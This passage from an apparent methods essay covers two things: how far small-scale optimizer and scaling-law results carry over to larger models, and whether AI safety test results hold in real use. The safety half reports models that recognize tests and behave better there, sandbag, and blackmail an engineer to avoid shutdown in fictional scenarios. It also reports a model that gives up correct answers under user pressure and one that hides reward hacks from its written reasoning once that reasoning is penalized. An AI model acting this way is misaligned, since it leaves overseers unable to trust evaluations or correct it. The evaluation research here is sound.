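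This may well explain the earlier result. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters against a full search and came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they describe this check only for AdamW. For Muon, they concluded from smaller models that only the learning rate needed retuning as size increased, but Qiu's team found that two settings had to change, one of which was weight decay.

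*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that weight decay mainly controls the overall size of a weight matrix, which determines how far each update turns it. Directly holding that size fixed raised Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10% to between 20% and 30%.

| Test of Muon | Settings for the largest model | Speedup over AdamW |
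|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 (1.2 billion parameters) | Learning rate predicted from smaller models | About 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues (1.4 billion) | Learning rate and weight decay rescaled for Muon | About 1.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues (1.4 billion) | Both rescaled by a rule for AdamW | Below 1.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 (1.2 billion) | Size of weight matrices fixed | 1.2 to 1.3 |

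The last row overstates Muon's advantage, because the same fix also helps AdamW. On a public benchmark, it cut the number of steps AdamW needed to reach a given loss from 5,625 to 4,875 or fewer. Qiu's comparison is fairer because AdamW got rescaled settings too. It suggests that most of the shrinkage up to about a billion parameters came from tuning, but it is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

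Poor tuning can reverse a trend. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, studied a version of Muon that reduces weight decay as the learning rate falls. With one shared setting, its advantage over ordinary Muon shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte (a measure of loss) as models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. After Xin tuned both versions, the advantage was much smaller but grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The shared setting had been far too high for the smallest models and less so for larger ones, and it hurt ordinary Muon more. The tuned trend is tentative because it rests on three sizes, and the two larger ones had only one seed per setting.

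### Different code and different data

By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but developers had widely adopted only a few. One group re-tested many of these changes in a shared setup and found that most made no meaningful difference. Most of the changes that helped were either minor or originally developed in the same codebase that the group used. The group suspected that gains depend strongly on implementation details.

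Later work has identified some of these details, including the order of the training data. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate for their comparison, but their code did not fully shuffle the data. According to Wen and colleagues, this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it is with proper shuffling. When Wen and colleagues ran Sophia in their own code, it gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

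As with PPO, the name of a method does not fully identify the treatment, because different codebases may contain different versions of it. The original Muon and a later version that applies weight decay to all weights have almost the same name, but Semenov and colleagues found that the later one performed much better at all three model sizes they tried.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, and training has to spread tokens evenly among them. The best way to spread them could depend on whether the code dropped tokens when a subnetwork was full, even if it dropped few. The developers switched to code that never drops any.

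A team can separate the effect of code from that of size by repeating the published experiment at the original model size in its own codebase. If the gain disappears, the cause is the code or the data, and testing larger models would only make the cause harder to find.

How often a model sees the same data can affect the result, as can the data's content. Suppose a team has 100 million tokens of mathematical text and wants it to make up 10% of the training data. A small model trained on a billion tokens sees each text once, but a larger one trained on 10 billion sees each ten times. Stronger weight decay might show no benefit in the small run but help in the large one, where memorization is a greater risk. Xin avoided this problem by giving smaller models smaller samples, so that models of every size saw web text once and code and mathematics four times.

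### When a lower loss is not the goal

Most of these experiments measure loss for a given amount of computation or data. An improvement in this measure can carry over to a larger model even if the improvement the developer wants does not.

One reason is that a design can be more efficient per operation but less efficient per hour. Microsoft AI found that a design with a mixture of experts in every layer was 1.03 times as efficient as its own per operation, but only 0.82 times as efficient per hour. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon kept its advantage per training step in image generators from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but that its longer steps canceled some or all of the time saved.

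Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them about 29,000 times in total. They measured how well each model learned a new task and how much of its earlier training it forgot. Models trained with Muon consistently had lower loss before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Muon was better only up to a certain number of training tokens per parameter, and AdamW was better beyond it.

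After fine-tuning on one set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 training tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model and at 10 for the 600-million-parameter model. A team that trained its models on 100 tokens per parameter and fine-tuned only the smallest would choose Muon, then find AdamW better at 600 million parameters. The crossover depended on the fine-tuning data, but it came earlier for larger models on all four datasets.

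This is also a reason to match the amount of data per parameter. Microsoft AI tested most changes to its model's design at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, while its main training runs typically use 500 to 1,000. Testing at the lower ratio saves computation, but it assumes that the designs would rank the same at the higher one.

### Scaling laws as claims about larger models

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. A common form is

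L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five quantities come from fitting the formula to finished runs. Using it for a model larger than any of those is a claim of external validity in the sense of König and colleagues, because it assumes that the same five numbers still apply.

Such claims have sometimes held over a very wide range. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. This is evidence against being skeptical of small experiments in general, as is the fact that developers could not plan large runs if nothing carried over.

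Predicting the loss of one recipe is easier than predicting the difference between two, though. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in computation, since loss falls slowly as computation grows. A forecast within 1% would be good enough for planning, but a 1% error in loss would correspond to about 20% of the computation, half of Muon's largest advantage. The difference is safer to predict if the errors for both recipes are in the same direction, as they may be when a team tunes both the same way.

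Scaling laws have also failed partly because a hyperparameter did not change with model size. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional computation on larger models. By their formula, ten times the computation called for about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Later work found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Gundlach and colleagues recount that researchers traced the error partly to the use of small models, uncounted parameters, and a warmup (the initial phase, when the learning rate rises) that was the same length for every model. They calculate that following the old advice at 2023 scale would have wasted almost three quarters of the computation.

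Fitting a separate law for each method is unreliable even within the tested range. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted separate laws for five optimizers and found that very different values of A and α describe the same runs almost equally well. For AdamW, A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. They propose fitting all five numbers only for AdamW and describing every other optimizer by two factors, one multiplying N and the other multiplying D. A factor of 1.4 on D, for example, means that training with that optimizer on 10 billion tokens is as effective as training with AdamW on 14 billion.

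This gives steadier fits and smaller errors in extrapolation. But it assumes that the two factors are the same at every size, and a developer needs to find out whether they are. If someone had compared LSTMs and transformers this way, the shared exponents would have ruled out the widening gap in advance. A team that uses the method should check whether the factors change when it fits them to the smaller and larger models separately.

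In a 2022 essay, *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far*, Jacob Steinhardt argued more optimistically that findings in machine learning often persist through large changes, even when nobody has an explicit model of why. One of his cases is adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model fail. Researchers discovered them in the image classifiers of 2013, and far larger models of other kinds have the same weakness.

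The work on optimizers partly supports him. Muon trained faster per token or per step than AdamW in most of these tests, at sizes from tens of millions of parameters to 15 billion and in quite different kinds of model. The size of the speedup varied, as did Muon's rank among other new optimizers and whether its advantage survived fine-tuning. Broad qualitative findings therefore seem to need less causal analysis than precise ones. But a developer deciding whether to switch optimizers usually needs a precise estimate, because a speedup of 1.4 may justify switching and one of 1.03 probably doesn't.

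### A procedure for relying on small runs

A team that wants to use small runs to decide on a change for a large one can proceed as follows:

1. Reproduce the gain at one small size, in the code and with the data mix that the large run will use.
2. Choose at least three sizes, each about three times the last. Keep tokens per parameter and the number of repetitions of each data source at the values planned for the large run.
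3. Tune the old and new versions separately at each size, with the same number of trials. If the best setting is at the edge of the range searched, extend the range.
4. Measure the gain on the outcome that matters, including training time and performance after fine-tuning. Use several seeds at the sizes where they are cheap.
5. Plot the gain against the logarithm of size and fit a trend. Write down what it predicts for a larger size, with a margin of error.
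6. Train both versions at that size, tune them again, and compare the result with the prediction.

A law fitted to the smaller models also predicts the best settings for larger ones, so the retuning in the last step is easy to skip. When Xin tested such a law, fitted to the two smallest sizes, it predicted settings for the third that were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Using these settings for both versions would have changed the measured advantage only from 0.0051 to 0.0045. Using them for just one version would have changed it to 0.0031 or 0.0065, depending on which version used them.

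Suppose a team measures a compute-equivalent gain of 1.40 at 100 million parameters, 1.30 at 300 million and 1.20 at 1 billion. Extending the trend in a straight line gives about 1.10 at 3 billion and no gain at 10 billion, but the gain might instead level off at 1.20. At 3 billion parameters, the two possibilities differ by 9% in computation, or about 0.013 at a loss of 3, so a slightly wrong learning rate could make one look like the other. If a test at 3 billion with a retuned learning rate gives 1.20, the straight line is wrong and the team needs to test another size before it can trust any trend. If the test gives 1.10, the team should not expect the change to help at 10 billion, even though it helped at every size tested.

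## Judging whether a safety result from tests holds in real use

Developers test a model in staged situations to predict how it will behave with real users. The tests are the source setting and real use is the target. The model is often the same in both, so its size and training code do not need selection nodes. But the situations differ, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

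### Test recognition in the causal graph

R is whether the model recognizes a situation as a test, and B is whether it misbehaves. The graph has an arrow from R to B, and S points to R because tests contain cues that real situations lack.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and 6% of the others. It recognizes 80% of the staged cases, so the developer measures

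0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2%.

In real use it takes only 5% of cases for tests, and the rate is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.75%.

This reweighting assumes that S has no other causal path to B. S probably does have others, because the 6% comes from staged cases that happened to look real, and these may be less tempting or less complicated than real cases.

Test recognition can also make safety training look effective when it is not. Suppose an earlier version of the model recognized no tests and misbehaved 6% of the time. Training teaches it to recognize 80% of staged cases and changes nothing else. Measured misbehavior falls from 6% to 2%, but in real use it stays at 6% if the model never mistakes real use for a test. Because training changes recognition, which in turn changes measured misbehavior, the developer has to know how often the model recognizes tests with and without the training.

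Tests of dangerous abilities have a related problem, since a model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test recognition and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Tools, users, tasks and length

Even a model that never recognized a test could behave differently in use, because other causes of its behavior also differ between the two settings. Each of these causes needs its own arrow from S.

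When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all its harmlessness training environments were chats without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this had been enough for models that mostly chat, but not for agents that act on their own. In fictional scenarios where the model could read and send email, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool descriptions to some training chats, although the tasks didn't need tools, and made the standing instructions more varied. The model then improved somewhat faster on the fictional scenarios. They made both changes at once, so the comparison does not show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

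Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight language models trivia questions and then objected to the answers. On 49 questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer when the user simply expressed doubt but kept it when the user was upset. On 15, it did the reverse. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 19 and 45. A test with only upset users would therefore make Qwen look steadier than it is with users who merely doubt it. The wording of the objection also matters. In an earlier study with one sentence for each kind of objection, the same researchers found a large difference between the two kinds in Llama-3.2-1B, but it disappeared when they used five sentences for each.

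A model that rarely misbehaves in short tests may misbehave often in longer tasks. If it has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step, independently of earlier steps, it will misbehave at least once in about 1% of ten-step tasks and 63% of thousand-step tasks. The chance per step may also change as a task goes on, which short tests cannot show.

Testers choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and most real requests do not, so the model may misbehave less often in use than in tests. A developer who knows how common each kind of situation is in use can reweight the test results to estimate the real rate, but only if the tests include the kinds that matter.

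A limited number of tests can also miss rare behavior. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent test cases, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million similar cases a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 incidents.

### Detecting recognition that the model does not mention

Developers must measure R before they can use it. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can search this text for remarks about being in a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

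*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can help judge whether a safety result holds in real use. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Developers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes internally treated the situation as a test without writing this down. The researchers supported these findings with other methods because the training does not directly reward true descriptions.

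Written reasoning is likely to become a worse measure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports on two warning signs: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what that reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increase the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase the second. The researchers call both imperfect proxies but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

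### Suppressing recognition

Knowing which cases a model recognized does not show what recognition does. Far-fetched scenarios may be both easier to recognize and more tempting, which would confound a comparison between recognized and unrecognized cases. Activation ablation offers a way to change recognition while leaving the scenario alone:

1. The developer records activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they look like a test. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction v.
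2. New pairs show whether v still separates tests from real situations.
3. The model runs on the staged cases while the developer removes v from its activations. An activation h becomes h − (h · v)v, so if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).
4. The developer checks that recognition has fallen, preferably with a method that did not help to find v.
5. The developer compares misbehavior with and without v, and also removes random directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount.

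Setting that part of the activation to its average in real conversations, rather than to zero, comes closer to testing what the model would do if it treated the case as real.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of 1,000 staged cases normally, 5% when direction v is removed, and 2.2% when a random direction is removed instead. General damage is then unlikely to explain the increase, and something in v was reducing the misbehavior. The developer should no longer rely on the 2% as an estimate of misbehavior in real use.

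The 5% still doesn't estimate misbehavior in real use, because the tasks, tools and users are staged and the suppression may have been incomplete. The direction v may also represent more than test recognition. A staged email that offers blackmail material looks suspicious, and a model that no longer notices this may also stop noticing real fraud. To check, the developer can remove v during ordinary tasks that require caution but contain no sign of a test. If this makes the model careless, the direction isn't specific to tests.

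If misbehavior stays at 2%, recognizing the tests may not affect it, or the model may still recognize them in another way. Later layers can compensate for a removed signal, as they do for disabled attention heads. An unchanged rate is therefore reassuring only if step 4 showed a large fall in recognition, and only about the kinds of cases tested.

### A direction that mattered in one model

It is an open question how far a result of this kind about test recognition carries over to other models. Aamir and Bin Adil examined the same question for another behavior, giving in to users. They asked whether models contain a direction for this behavior and whether removing it makes the models hold on to correct answers.

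They used 568 trivia questions and four kinds of objection, each with five wordings. For every question on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others, they compared its activations just before the second answer, and they used the average difference as the direction. They tested the direction on held-out questions by measuring the probability that a case of giving in scores higher than a case of resisting. Chance is 0.5, and they had decided in advance to require 0.70.

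The five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer failed, and the three larger ones passed. The same procedure perfectly separated conversations with and without an objection in all eight models, so a broken procedure does not explain the failures. The researchers then removed the direction from three models, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose direction had failed, as the negative control.

| Model | Separation | Correct answers abandoned for wrong ones | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
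|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 (passed) | – | Not tested, to limit spending |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |

Removing the direction reduced the behavior in Qwen2.5-7B, but about three quarters of it remained. The finding did not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where the interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen.

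Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the directions that separate the cases well are the ones that affect behavior. Three models are little evidence for this, and the negative control is weaker than they suggest. The control's interval includes −4.8, the effect in the larger Qwen model. The two effects differ by 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so the data do not show that removal worked better in the larger model. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would have been a closer control.

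The direction may also reflect the wording of the objections. Each question had only one conversation per kind of objection, so the researchers always compared giving in to one kind with resisting another. To check this, they calculated a separate direction within each kind. These directions were all broadly similar, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Running a model with less precise numbers changed the verdict on about one conversation in ten. If a developer tests at one precision and serves users at another, precision needs its own arrow from S. The software used for ablation made Llama repeat itself in loops in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in ordinary software. The looping was equally common with and without the direction, so it does not bias the comparison between those two conditions, but the ablated model was not quite the one users would get.

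Making a model less likely to change its answers after objections may also make it correct fewer mistakes. Objections led Qwen2.5-7B to change 18.3% of its correct answers, but also to correct 19.4% of its wrong ones, so a developer should measure both rates.

### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues used the fictional blackmail scenarios as a test, which Claude Sonnet 4 failed. They first tried the obvious remedy of training on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and resists it. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data of this kind.

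Training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The model learned to handle a certain kind of scenario but did not behave better in general. Such training can make a model harder to judge, because it removes the test failures that would have warned of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

Another dataset consists of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Training on this dataset's 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as much data, matched the best result on the test and produced a model that also did better in the audits.

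Kutasov and colleagues used component ablations to find which parts of the process for writing these chats mattered. Without the step that improved the users' questions, misbehavior was 2%, within the margin of error of the full process. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, misbehavior was 19%. The rewriting clearly matters, but part of its effect may come from making the answers longer or clearer. A placebo, in which Claude rewrites the answers without seeing the statement, would show how much the statement's content contributes.

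Lindsey is more pessimistic about alignment training as a whole, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a scenario about sabotaging research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Some training does carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents worked on several benchmarks for each problem at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the form of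 one test.

The disagreement is therefore about how common narrow improvements are. A developer can check whether a particular improvement is narrow by auditing the model on cases that differ from the training data. But if the model recognizes both the original test and the audit as tests, good results on both show only that the improvement carries over to new tasks, not that it carries over to situations the model takes for real.

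### A penalty that hid the behavior

Tests can also mislead when the treatment changes the measurement directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacks* (ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

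Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, according to the passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), so openly discussed shortcuts appeared to fall. But features typical of hacks became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

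| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this calculation, unmentioned hacks quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell much more, possibly because the model wrote about its hacks more briefly or in other terms. A developer who counted those words would have reported a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

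In the causal graph, an arrow runs from hacking to the written reasoning, which is why the reasoning is useful as a measure of hacking. The penalty added a direct arrow from the treatment to the reasoning. The text could then change because the model hacked less or because the model wrote about hacking less. This is a failure of construct validity, and more training runs would not have corrected it.

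Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, and the frequency of the words stayed about the same throughout. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in words, but not that it caused the rise in hacking, which may have come from the rest of the training. To find out, one would have to compare the solutions in the two runs.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already shown, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that a weaker model could catch OpenAI's o3-mini hacking its coding tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. They also warned that training against such monitoring could teach a model to hide its misbehavior. A developer who wants to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring should leave it out of the reward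 and judge the effect of training from what the model does.

### Models trained to misbehave

Developers rarely know everything that is wrong with a model, so they cannot tell how many problems an audit missed. One solution is to train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether auditors discover the misbehavior. Researchers call such models *model organisms*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model organism, and AI agents using the method did better than agents with other tools. Anthropic (2025) included trials with model organisms in the part of its pilot risk report on whether deception could distort its evidence that a model had no consistent dangerous goals.

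The argument for relying on models with planted faults is that the cause of the fault is known. A developer can plant a fault in some copies of a model but not others, have auditors examine all of them without knowing which is which, and count both misses and false alarms. The developer can't do this with a collection of ordinary models. A failure is especially informative, because an audit that misses a simple planted fault should not reassure anyone about subtler ones.

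However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers often create it with a narrow set of examples, which may leave a stronger trace than months of varied training would. Planted faults also behave differently across models. Training models to exploit flaws in coding tasks has made some of them misbehave much more widely, but not consistently across models or training runs. In a selection diagram, S points to how the fault arose. If natural faults leave different traces, S also points to whether the audit finds the fault.

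How much this matters depends on the detection rates. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault. The audit finds 90% of planted faults and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. If it finds natural faults equally often, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.2%.

If it finds only 30% of natural faults, the chance is 7.6%, and the audit has told the developer little.

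Trials with model organisms cannot show which of these figures is right, but past failures that nobody planted can help. The blackmail in Claude 4 was one, and Lindsey lists later cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers can give auditors saved copies of such models, without saying what went wrong, and compare the detection rate with the rate for planted faults. The comparison would still make the audit look somewhat better than it is, because it can only include natural faults that somebody has already found.
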